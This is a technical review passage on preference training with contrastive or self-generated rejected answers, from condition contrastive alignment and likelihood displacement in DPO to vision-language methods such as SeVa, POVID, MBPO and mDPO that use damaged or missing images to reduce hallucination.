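Condition contrastive alignment (CCA) relies on a theorem from noise-contrastive estimation, which learns a ratio of probabilities by training a classifier. The classifier receives real pictures, some with their own label and some with a label from another picture, and its score $r(x,c)$ is the log-odds that the label belongs to the picture. Matching pairs occur with frequency $p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$ and random pairs with frequency $p(x)\,p(c)$, so the best score is $\log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}$, which is the quantity that guidance amplifies.

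Instead of training a separate classifier, Chen and colleagues set the score to $\beta \log (p_\theta / p_\phi)$, where $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $p_\phi$ is a frozen copy. For a picture with its own label $c$ and a wrong label $\bar c$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid c)}{p_\phi(x \mid c)}\right) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x \mid \bar c)}{p_\phi(x \mid \bar c)}\right).$$

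In theory, $\beta$ equals $1/s$. The weight $\lambda$ shifts the optimal score by $-\log \lambda$, which compensates for the constant that rescales the target distribution. That constant is hard to compute, so $\lambda$ is tuned by experiment. The rejected examples are real pictures with the wrong label, not pictures generated by the model. They serve as blind answers because they follow $p(x)$, the distribution of pictures when the label is ignored.

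CCA needed only one epoch of fine-tuning, about 1% of the length of pretraining. Such models are usually scored by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. For the 343-million-parameter LlamaGen-L, CCA lowered FID from 19.07 to 3.41 without guidance. Guided sampling gives 3.07 but takes twice the computation. For the 3-billion-parameter version, CCA reached 2.69 and guided sampling 2.18. Like guidance, CCA also made the pictures less varied.

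These experiments used $\beta = 0.02$, which would correspond to a guidance strength of 50 if training had reached the optimum. Chen and colleagues used guided sampling at a strength of 3 for their side-by-side comparison of sample pictures. They also found that $\beta$ controlled the results less predictably than $\lambda$. The theory gives the right direction, but its formula for guidance strength does not describe the trained model.

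They also tested DPO and unlikelihood training on the same matched and mismatched pairs. Unlikelihood training raises the probability of good examples and lowers the probability of bad ones, without using a frozen reference model. The table gives FID without guidance.

| Training | LlamaGen-L | VAR-d24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.00 | 6.20 |
| DPO | 61.69 | 7.53 |
| Unlikelihood training | 12.22 | 5.55 |
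| CCA | 3.43 | 2.63 |

During DPO training, the probability of the correctly labelled pictures fell steadily. CCA has a separate term that rewards raising this probability, whereas DPO rewards only widening the gap between the probabilities of the two examples.

### Whether guidance is the right target

Hur, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, argue that a model trained to copy guidance also copies its flaws. Guidance uses a single direction to improve both picture quality and agreement with the label, so pushing for quality exaggerates the label. In a small test with three classes of points along a spiral, methods that copy guidance produced points outside the region of the real data. The yellow banana that a model described as green under contrastive decoding is a similar case.

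Their alternative contrasts the model's prediction on a real picture with its prediction on a picture it generated itself. If $f$ is the prediction, $x$ the real picture and $\tilde x$ the generated one, the target is

$$f(x) + s\,\bigl(f(x) - f(\tilde x)\bigr).$$

Real pictures are available only during training, so the model learns to produce the corrected prediction directly. Because generated pictures can be poor, the method replaces only about 20% of the patches in a real picture with generated ones. For generation from labels, the method adds this correction to ordinary guidance.

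On LlamaGen-L, SCALE reached an FID of 2.58, compared with 3.43 for CCA and 3.07 for guided sampling. Guidance-free training, an earlier method that copies guidance, is identical to SCALE with the new contrast switched off. It scored 2.88, so the new contrast accounts for an improvement of 0.30. On the diffusion model DiT-XL/2, the contrast improved FID from 1.99 to 1.87. Guidance-free training beat guided sampling on both models in Hur and colleagues' results, which counts against their claim that guidance limits the performance of methods that copy it.

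### When chosen answers become less likely

The fall in probability that Chen and colleagues saw under DPO also occurs in language models. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement. The loss falls, but the chosen answers become less probable on average. Suppose that, for the green banana, training moves the probability of "green" from 0.5 to 0.3, "yellow" from 0.4 to 0.01, and "brown" from 0.1 to 0.69. The log-odds of "green" over "yellow" rise by 3.2, so the loss on that pair improves, but the model now usually answers "brown". This can't happen in the ideal result, because "brown" would also appear in the pairs often enough to fix its probability.

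Razin and colleagues produced the effect with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". A language model scores each token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token. Training on this pair pushes the state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". The subtraction cancels much of what the two words share, including their negative meaning, and the remaining direction can point towards "Yes".

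For longer answers, they add up the model's internal states over all the tokens of the chosen answer, giving $s^+$, and do the same for the rejected answer, giving $s^-$. Their similarity score is

$$\text{CHES} = s^+ \cdot s^- - \lVert s^+ \rVert^2.$$

On the UltraFeedback dataset, the higher a group of pairs scored, the more probability its chosen answers lost, without exception for the models shown. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text, did not predict the loss.

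"The banana is green" and "The banana is yellow" are a limiting case. The state that predicts each token depends only on the tokens before it, so when two answers differ only in their last token, $s^+$ and $s^-$ are identical. The score is then zero, the highest value possible for two sums of equal norm, and the result depends on the vectors for "green" and "yellow", as in the one-word experiment. Degraded-input answers often closely resemble the chosen ones, so designers should track the probability of the chosen answers as well as the gap.

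Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs for the two models they tested. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of chosen answers also prevented it, but filtering the pairs increased refusals more.

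*DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test questions as well as on the training data. Won and colleagues offer another explanation for displacement. They argue that when preferences reflect many different qualities at once, learning them spreads probability over more answers and so lowers it for the typical ones. The two explanations are compatible, but only the similarity score identifies which pairs to remove.

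### Rejected answers the model would not give anyway

Some negatives do little harm but teach the model little. Suppose the blind run replies that no image is attached 79% of the time, and otherwise names colours in the same proportions as before. All three colours become less likely in $P^-$ by the same factor, which cancels when the formula is rescaled. The optimum for the colours is therefore unchanged, but only 21% of the pairs now contain information about them. In the other 79%, the model can lower the loss by further reducing the probability of a reply it would almost never give with a photo.

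Pan and colleagues argue that, in general, two sets of rejected answers lead to similar policies if they differ only where chosen answers are rare. When they kept the best available answers as the chosen ones in their UltraFeedback experiments and varied the quality of the rejected ones, the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. When they kept the worst answers as the rejected ones and improved the chosen ones, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5.

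### Learning from the difference alone

With self-generated negatives, the chosen answers are usually no better than what the model already produces, so any improvement has to come from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that difference is enough, first by counting the bold section headings in each answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers as chosen and two-heading answers as rejected raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. Swapping chosen and rejected gave 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings gave 6.1.

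The model had learned to add more headings, and it used far more than any answer in the data did. This extrapolation is useful when the answers in each pair differ in the intended way, but training would amplify an accidental difference just as readily.

The method also worked for general ability. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the model worse. In these, the chosen and rejected answers came from much stronger models than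 the one being trained, and the probability of both kinds of answer fell.

These results seem to conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, who started from the same Tülu model and found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. Widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen answers stayed the same, while better chosen answers with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7. But Geng and colleagues also found that gains were smaller when the chosen answers were much worse than the model's own, and that the gap had little effect once it was large enough. The gaps that Pan and colleagues tested may already have been that large, though the two groups measured quality on different scales.

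The experiment closest to using self-generated negatives had a smaller effect. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning it only on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered the average to 63.2.

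They also proved a version of the result for a simple linear classifier. A student that learns to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's can improve even if it is already better than both. This requires that the teachers' errors not reinforce the student's own, which is usually true in high dimensions if the teachers are unrelated to the student.

With self-generated negatives, however, the student is its own better teacher. Let $a_0$ be the cosine similarity between the student and the perfect classifier, and $a_r$ that between the rejected teacher and the perfect classifier. If both are positive, their condition reduces to

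$$\cos(\text{student}, \text{rejected teacher}) > \frac{a_r}{a_0}.$$

When $a_0 = 0.9$ and $a_r = 0.5$, which correspond to accuracies of 86% and 67%, training improves the student only if its similarity to the rejected teacher is above 0.56. If their errors are unrelated, the similarity is 0.45 and training makes the student worse. In this simple setting, a degraded run is a useful negative only if it shares enough of the model's existing errors. The noised photos of fruit did not meet this condition during decoding, because the noise changed the model's wrong count.

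## Answers given without the image, or with a damaged one, as rejected answers

From early 2024, several groups used this contrast to build preference data for vision-language models. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Take an image and a question, and obtain a chosen answer that fits the intact image.
2. Remove or damage the image and let the model answer the same question. This gives the rejected answer.
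3. Discard useless pairs, such as those with two identical answers.
4. Train with DPO, normally with the intact image in place for both answers.

Some other methods keep a single answer and compare its probability under two images.

Many methods that use this pipeline train on data that is only partly self-generated, because the chosen answers come from elsewhere. Bootstrapped preference optimization (BPO; Pi, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*) takes them from existing training datasets, as does POVID (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024, *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*). In SeVa (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*), the model writes both answers. It also writes both in STIC (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing Large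 Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*), but with a better prompt for the chosen answer.

| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| BPO | Dataset annotation | Model's answer to a noised image, or the annotation with errors added by the model's language component |
| POVID | Dataset annotation | Annotation with errors added by GPT-4V, plus the model's likeliest tokens for a noised image |
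| SeVa | Model's answer to the intact image | Model's answer to a noised image |
| STIC | Model's description under a step-by-step prompt | Model's description of a corrupted image, or under a misleading prompt |

If an annotator wrote the chosen answer and the model wrote the rejected one, the two answers differ in author as well as in image. The model can then lower the loss by copying the annotator's style. SeVa's pairs do not have this problem.

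### What the damage adds

Pi and colleagues produce one kind of rejected answer by adding noise to the image encoder's output instead of to the pixels. In their example, a bear sits on a horse, and the question is what is on the horse's back. As the noise increases, "bear" becomes less likely, until words such as "person" and "man" are more likely. For the second kind, the language component rewrites an annotation to include a few plausible errors.

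After LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained on about 168,000 pairs, its score on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions graded by GPT-4, rose from 31.7 to 36.8. The share of its image descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 45.9% to 31.9%. The unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B now scores about 62 on MM-Vet, so the comparisons within each study are more useful than the absolute scores.

Two of those comparisons help separate the effect of the damage from other sources of the gain. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone reached 33.3 on MM-Vet, so the annotations account for some of the gain. Pi and colleagues also ran DPO with the model's own answers as the rejected ones, which scored 32.4 when the model saw intact images and 34.3 when it saw noised ones. Because the model wrote the rejected answers in both cases, the extra 1.9 points probably come from the damage. The remaining 2.5 points of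 BPO's gain came with the edited annotations, which need no damaged image.

STIC started from 6,000 unlabelled photographs. For each one, the model wrote the chosen description from a detailed prompt. About half of the rejected descriptions came from prompts that invited it to describe imaginary objects, and the rest from photos with distorted colours or low resolution. When the colours were distorted in a photo of a skier in a blue and yellow jacket, the model described a purple jacket, which is a useful error to train against. At low resolution, its description had the right colours but left open whether the person held a ski or a snowboard, so rejecting it mostly penalises vagueness.

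A second stage then fine-tuned the model on a small part of its old instruction data, with its own image descriptions added to the prompts. Together, the two stages raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks by 4.0 points. When Deng and colleagues dropped the rejected answers and fine-tuned only on the chosen ones, the average over three benchmarks was 2.5 points lower. The rejected answers helped, but the chosen and rejected descriptions also came from different prompts, so the comparison doesn't separate what the model learned about images from what it learned about the format that the better prompt asked for.

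Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to the plain pipeline in *Beyond Human Data*. Their model, again LLaVA-1.5-7B, wrote the questions and both answers to each, and was given a noised image when writing the rejected answer. One round of DPO raised the score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation about images, from 59.6 to 62.8, and MM-Vet from 31.7 to 33.7. Hallucination hardly changed, as the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination went from 35.1 to 34.4% and accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell from 71.7 to 70.4%. If the pairs had mainly taught the model to rely on the image, the hallucination scores should have improved at least as much as the conversation scores.

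This changed when the model also checked whether its questions could be answered from the image, revised its chosen answers using its own description of the image, and trained on an extra loss term that raised the probability of the revised description. With all three additions, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell to 25.2% after one round and 20.5% after three. By then the descriptions also covered slightly fewer of the real objects (49.4% against 51.8%). The extra loss term helped most on the yes/no questions, where it alone raised accuracy to 74.8%.

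STIC's loss has a similar term, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, for the chosen answer. Plain DPO can lower the probability of chosen answers, and such terms counter this. In BPO, the probability of chosen answers stayed roughly level without such a term, while the probability of rejected answers fell steadily.

### Medium damage works best

SeVa is the simplest method to set up. Zhu and colleagues took 16,000 questions, mostly about text in images, and generated two answers to each, one from the intact image and one from a damaged copy. The two answers were identical in about half the pairs, so they discarded those and trained on the other 8,000. They also varied the damage and compared the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

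| Damage | MM-Vet | MMBench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.5 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Mirror image | 33.7 | 64.4 | 86.7 |
| Random crop, resized | 33.8 | 65.5 | 86.8 |
| Automatic mix of edits (AutoAug) | 35.0 | 65.4 | 86.5 |
| Weaker noise | 37.2 | 65.6 | 86.7 |
| Mix of edits used in contrastive learning (MoCo) | 37.0 | 65.2 | 86.6 |
| Stronger noise | 34.6 | 65.2 | 86.6 |

Medium damage to the image gave the best MM-Vet score. In a finer test, the score peaked between 500 and 800 steps of noise. The gap between the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected answers kept growing as noise increased, so heavily damaged images gave pairs that were easier to tell apart but less useful for training.

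This fits the theory of the ideal DPO solution, in which a slight change to the model's normal answers is enough at $\beta = 0.1$, the value SeVa used. Very weak damage leaves most answers unchanged or changes only their wording, while very strong damage produces answers that the model would never give to an intact image. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the model had to complete a sentence listing a knife and one other object, and the correct answer was "plate". With some noise, it preferred "fork", a real error caused by its language prior. With more noise, it preferred "pixel", because it was describing the noise.

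However, the evidence for a best level of damage comes almost entirely from MM-Vet, where scores for the six kinds of damage differed by up to 3.5 points. On POPE they differed by up to 0.3 points, and strong noise did as well as weak noise. GPT-4 grades MM-Vet and may favour the longer answers that SeVa's models wrote.

One of SeVa's examples shows why length is a concern. Asked to introduce a film from a still, the original model described two men in suits. The trained model named *Casablanca* and said Sydney Greenstreet played Victor Laszlo, who was actually played by Paul Henreid. Zhu and colleagues present the longer answer as a gain in knowledge, but it also contains a new error.

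POVID limits the damage in another way, by building the rejected answer from the chosen one instead of having the model write a whole answer to the noised image. At each position, it gives the model the noised image and the chosen answer up to that point, and takes the most likely next token. The result is the chosen answer with some words replaced, such as "fork" for "plate". POVID generates these tokens afresh during the final stage of training, so they reflect the model's current errors.

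POVID also breaks the rule in step 4. Write $R(y \mid x)$ for the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference's. With $x$ as the question with the intact image and $x^n$ as the question with the noised one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\alpha R(y_w \mid x) - \beta_1 R(y_l^t \mid x) - \beta_2 R(y_l^n \mid x^n)\bigr).$$

Here $y_l^t$ is the annotation with GPT-4V's errors, and $y_l^n$ is the answer with replaced words. The last term makes "fork" less likely when the image is noisy, but the developers care about clean images, so the term is useful only if the benefit carries over to them. Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.4% over other preference methods, but GPT-4V's edits were the only rejected answers in the first three of the four training epochs.

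### Blind continuations of a shared first half

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, removed the image entirely to produce rejected answers for training InternVL2-8B, an open model from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The model first answers a question with the image. The program then keeps the first half of this answer and has the model write a new ending without the image. The original answer is the chosen one, and the version with the new ending is the rejected one.

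Suppose the answer is "The fruit in the bowl is a banana. It is green and has a brown spot near the stem." Given the first sentence but no image, the model might continue "It is yellow and looks ripe." Both answers have the same opening, tone and format. The model is also much less likely to reply that no image is attached, because it is continuing a description.

The shared half $y_{<j}$ also drops out of the loss, because it adds the same amount to both implicit rewards. With $y_{\ge j}$ as the original ending and $\tilde y_{\ge j}$ as the blind one, the difference is

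$$\hat r_w - \hat r_l = \beta\bigl[R(y_{\ge j} \mid x, y_{<j}) - R(\tilde y_{\ge j} \mid x, y_{<j})\bigr].$$

DPO therefore gains nothing from preferring one kind of opening over another. The endings still differ in length, among other things. Chosen answers average 211 tokens and rejected ones 171. They share about 106 tokens, so the blind endings average about 65 tokens and the original endings about 106. A model could partly satisfy the loss by writing more in the second half.

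Wang and colleagues argue that the blind ending is the worse one in each pair because blind endings contain more hallucinations. This is probably true on average but not in every pair, since a blind ending can be correct. They also asked the model to begin many answers with background knowledge or a description of the image. This gives the model more to work from when it finishes an answer without the image and keeps the quality gap between the two endings small, which is consistent with SeVa's result on medium damage.

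They compared the blind endings with RLAIF-V, a pipeline that takes more computation because it splits each answer into claims and checks each one. Both versions used RLAIF-V's questions and chosen answers and differed only in the rejected answers. The table gives the percentage of responses with hallucinations on Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench, and the percentage of mentioned objects that were hallucinated on Object HalBench.

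| Training | Object HalBench, responses | Object HalBench, mentions | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 8.7 | 40.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 7.3 | 3.9 | 32.3 |
| Blind endings | 7.6 | 4.1 | 31.3 |

The results are nearly the same, and on one set of questions the blind endings used 571 tokens per pair, compared with 993 for RLAIF-V. But the chosen answers in this test had already gone through RLAIF-V's selection. The test shows that blind endings can replace carefully selected rejected answers, but it doesn't show whether the whole pipeline would do as well with chosen answers that RLAIF-V hadn't selected.

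The full model, InternVL2-8B-MPO, improved from 58.3% to 67.0% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images. Blind endings can't account for much of that gain, because they supplied only about 750,000 pairs. Another 2.5 million came from questions with known answers, with a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer.

Training on this scale with DPO alone sometimes made models produce gibberish. Wang and colleagues therefore combined three losses:

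$$\mathcal{L} = w_p \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + w_q \mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} + w_g \mathcal{L}_{\text{generation}}.$$

The quality loss pushes the implicit reward of each chosen answer above a running average and that of each rejected answer below it. The generation loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answer. In a comparison of preference losses on a science reasoning benchmark, DPO and its variants barely improved step-by-step answers without the generation loss.

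### Damage aimed at the correct answer

Random noise does not target what the question is about. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, compute the damage for each question instead. Their method, MBPO, begins by selecting chosen answers from an instruction dataset. It favours those with a high image information gain, which compares the answer's probability with the real image $I$ and with an entirely black image $I_b$:

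$$\text{IIG} = \log p(y \mid q, I) - \log p(y \mid q, I_b).$$

This is the log ratio that contrastive decoding uses, applied here to choose data.

MBPO then changes the image to make the model as unlikely as possible to give the chosen answer. For each pixel, the gradient shows whether a slightly higher or lower value would make that answer less likely. MBPO changes every pixel's value by a small step in that direction, keeps the total change within a fixed limit, and repeats this 20 times. The model's answer to the altered image becomes the rejected answer.

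Liu and colleagues trained on 10,000 such pairs with a variant of GRPO in which the chosen answer always gets a reward of 2 and the rejected answer gets 0. They also added about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions. The model sampled 16 answers to each question and got a reward of 2 for each correct answer. The table gives the percentage of image descriptions with a hallucinated object.

| Training | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
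|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 14.1 |
| Pairs from random noise | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| Pairs from targeted damage | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Questions with checked answers only | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Targeted damage and checked answers | 7.5 | 6.4 |

Targeted damage reduced hallucination far more than random noise did, but it did not similarly improve general performance. Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score fell from 62.2 to 61.3 with targeted pairs and to 61.5 with random ones. Training on the 2,000 checked questions, which involve no damaged images, achieved most of the same reduction in hallucination. Where correct answers are available, rewarding them directly is a serious alternative to contrasting answers to intact and damaged images.

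Liu and colleagues say that the altered images make the model fall back on its language prior. When asked to name the historical landmarks in a picture, Qwen2-VL mentioned only "a castle" if the image had random noise, but named the Colosseum and the Pantheon if it had targeted damage. A prior would suggest those landmarks. However, the procedure only makes the correct answer unlikely and does not steer the model towards the prior. The altered pixels might instead resemble other objects to the image encoder, in which case the model would be accurately describing what the encoder represented. The low information gain of the rejected answers does not show which explanation is right, because the real image would not support either kind of error.

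They also trained both Qwen models on the published BPO and POVID data. BPO's data lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucination to 8.7% for Qwen2-VL and 9.9% for Qwen2.5-VL. POVID's data raised it to 11.6% for Qwen2-VL and lowered it to 10.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. Other models had written the rejected answers in these datasets, so they were no longer self-generated when used to train Qwen, which may explain some of the difference from MBPO.

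### The same text as characters and as a picture

In *Same Semantics, Different Paths*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare giving a model a long document as text with giving it the same document as pictures of the pages, which pass through the image encoder. The pictures used fewer tokens in their tests, about 8,100 on average instead of 20,700, and roughly halved the processing time, but the model understood them less well. On VTCBench, a test of long documents in picture form, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.6 with ordinary text and 35.1 with pictures. Changing the font and spacing lowered the picture score further, although the words stayed the same.

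The SPIRAL method removes questions that the text run got wrong, then takes the chosen answer from the text run and the rejected answer from the picture run. Training scores both answers with the *picture* as the input. This reverses the usual pipeline, which trains with the better input. The developers want the model to work well on the picture, the worse input, because it takes less compute to process.

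The reversal gives DPO a much clearer target. Let $P^+$ be the distribution of answers to the text and $P^-$ that of answers to the picture. The reference model also receives the picture, so $\pi_{\text{ref}} = P^-$, and without filtering the ideal solution is

$$\pi^* \propto P^- \left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is $P^+$, so the model would answer from the picture just as it does from the text. In the usual pipeline, the solution starts from $P^+$ and moves beyond it, to a point where there is no evidence from any run of the model that the answers are good. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Liang and colleagues used, the ideal solution goes beyond $P^+$ here too. If the text run gives the right answer with probability 0.8 and the picture run gives it with probability 0.4, the optimal probability is almost 1. This is harmless when the text run favours the right answer,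 but when it favours a wrong one, the model would become equally certain of that.

They compared DPO with two other ways to use the text run. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the text run's answer. In on-policy distillation, the model writes an answer from the picture, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards those of the text run. The table gives VTCBench scores by number of training examples.

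| Training | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.3 | 50.3 | 53.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 49.9 | 54.0 | not tested |

Fine-tuning's score rose from 45.4 to 48.4 as the data grew. It was ahead of DPO on the smallest set and behind it on the largest. Distillation needed far less data, though each example takes more work to produce because the model must write a new answer. Both DPO and distillation came close to the model's score of 55.6 on ordinary text. They also made the model much less sensitive to the text's appearance. The harshest font and spacing changes lowered the original model's score by 14.9 points, the fine-tuned model's by 5.9, and the DPO model's by 2.6.

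Matching the two inputs accounts for only part of the improvement. On the reasoning questions, the DPO model scored 44.2 from pictures, while the original scored 37.3 from text. Overshooting could explain DPO's result, but distillation, which aims only to match the text run, also beat the original's text score, with 40.7. Practice at the task probably helped both, because the training questions resembled those in the benchmark. The gains on other tests were smaller. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where an answer combines facts from several articles, DPO raised the score from 40.9 to 48.2, and fine-tuning lowered it to 36.3.

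### Fine-tuning on corrected errors

BPO and STIC both did better with rejected answers than with fine-tuning on the chosen ones alone. This could mean that the preference loss is needed, or only that the rejected answers contain information about the model's mistakes. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, tested the second explanation. (Ke Zhu is the first author of both this paper and SeVa.)

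Their method, nSFT, turns the model's mistakes into ordinary training examples. GPT-4 receives the model's answer, a reference answer and a list of common visual errors, such as wrong colours, counts and positions. It finds the mistakes and writes questions and correct answers about them. If the model mistakes a travel book for a recipe book, GPT-4 writes one question about whether it is a travel book (yes) and another about whether it is a recipe book (no). The model then trains on these examples and the reference answers with the usual fine-tuning loss. The model never trains on the wrong answer itself, and training needs no frozen reference model in memory.

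The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 10,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction data. CHAIR is the average of its two measures, and lower is better.

| Training | MM-Vet | POPE | CHAIR | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 85.9 | 32.0 | 58.0 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 31.2 | 86.3 | 29.1 | 57.0 |
| DPO, reference against model's answer | 33.9 | 85.9 | 30.7 | 57.6 |
| SeVa | 32.5 | 85.6 | 28.2 | 58.0 |
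| nSFT | 34.2 | 87.4 | 25.4 | 58.4 |

On two other data sources, nSFT was again best or close to it on most tests, though SeVa scored higher on MM-Vet with one of them. On the larger LLaVA-NeXT-13B, nSFT and DPO were about equal. The preference loss is therefore not essential, and much of its benefit seems to come from showing the model where it goes wrong.

This does not make self-generated contrasts unnecessary, because nSFT uses much better information. It relies on GPT-4 and the reference answers to identify the mistake and the right answer, whereas SeVa uses only the fact that two answers differ. When Zhu and colleagues removed the list of visual errors from GPT-4's instructions, the POPE score fell from 86.5 to 86.0, almost back to the untrained model's 85.9. Detailed questions about an image might also help if GPT-4 wrote them without access to the model's mistakes, and a control using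 such questions would show how much the mistakes contribute.

Another of their tests added a penalty for moving away from the reference model, similar to the one in DPO, to plain fine-tuning, which has none. With 5,000 captions, the penalty raised the TextVQA score from 56.6 to 57.8, compared with 58.1 for SeVa, and the MMBench score from 63.6 to 64.2, compared with 65.0. When DPO outperforms fine-tuning, as in BPO and STIC, part of the advantage attributed to rejected answers may therefore come from staying close to the original model.

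The two kinds of training also correct errors differently. Rejected answers seem to be most useful for removing a model's worst outputs, and corrected examples for teaching it the right ones. When asked for the colour of a computer's desktop, LLaVA originally gave "white" a logit of 20.65 and the correct answer, "red", 20.29. DPO lowered "white" to 19.72 and left "red" almost unchanged at 20.32, while nSFT left "white" almost unchanged at 20.61 and raised "red" to 21.33. GPT-4's accuracy ratings of longer answers about held-out caption images fit this pattern. The ten worst answers averaged 1.72 out of 10 after SeVa and 0.70 after nSFT, while the ten best averaged 9.4 and 9.5.

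## Comparing the same answer under the real and the damaged image

Even when the rejected answer was written from a damaged image, training still compares the two answers under one image, and a model can learn that comparison without using the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed this with ordinary preference data in *MDPO*. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open vision-language model, on 10,000 examples, each with an image, a question, a better answer and a worse one. They also trained a version on the same examples with the images removed. They tested both versions on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions for which GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 6, and the one trained without images did as well or slightly better. Wang and colleagues call this problem unconditional preference, because the model learns which answers are preferred regardless of the image.

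The result is suggestive, but DPO with images raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so the two runs may have matched partly because the model learned little in either.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, show how text alone can satisfy the loss. With $m$ as the image and $q$ as the question, they split the model's preference for the chosen answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$ into two parts:

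$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{from the text}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{from the image}}.$$

DPO rewards an increase in the total, regardless of which part it comes from. Self-generated negatives make the text-only solution more likely. If the model usually answers "yellow" to questions about bananas when it can't see the image, it can lower its loss by making "yellow" less likely for every banana, including yellow ones.

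### The mDPO loss

The remedy is a second comparison that keeps the answer fixed and changes the image. Let $\hat r(m,y)$ be DPO's implicit reward for answer $y$ with image $m$. With $m_w$ as the real image and $m_l$ as a damaged copy, mDPO adds two terms to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\hat r(m_w,y_w) - \hat r(m_l,y_w)\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\hat r(m_w,y_w) - \delta\bigr).$$

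A preference that comes only from the text raises $\hat r$ equally for both images, so it cannot reduce the image loss. DPO often lowers the probability of chosen answers, and the anchor counters this. Wang and colleagues set $\delta = 0$, which pushes the chosen answer to become more likely than under the reference model.

The table shows how much each term contributes for Bunny. The last column gives the percentage of responses on Object HalBench that contain a hallucinated object.

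| Training | MMHal-Bench score | Responses with hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 27.0 |

The image comparison helped more than the anchor, and using both worked best. About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from questions that assume something false about the picture, one of the benchmark's eight question types. The score on these rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On questions about attributes, such as colour, mDPO scored 3.08, below the untrained model's 3.92. These differences are rough because each type has only 12 questions.

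On AMBER, Bunny's descriptions covered 67.4% of the real objects after mDPO and 74.1% after DPO, so part of the fall in hallucination may come from naming fewer objects. That explanation does not fit LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose coverage stayed near the original level (52.4% compared with 51.8%) while the share of its descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 24.5%.

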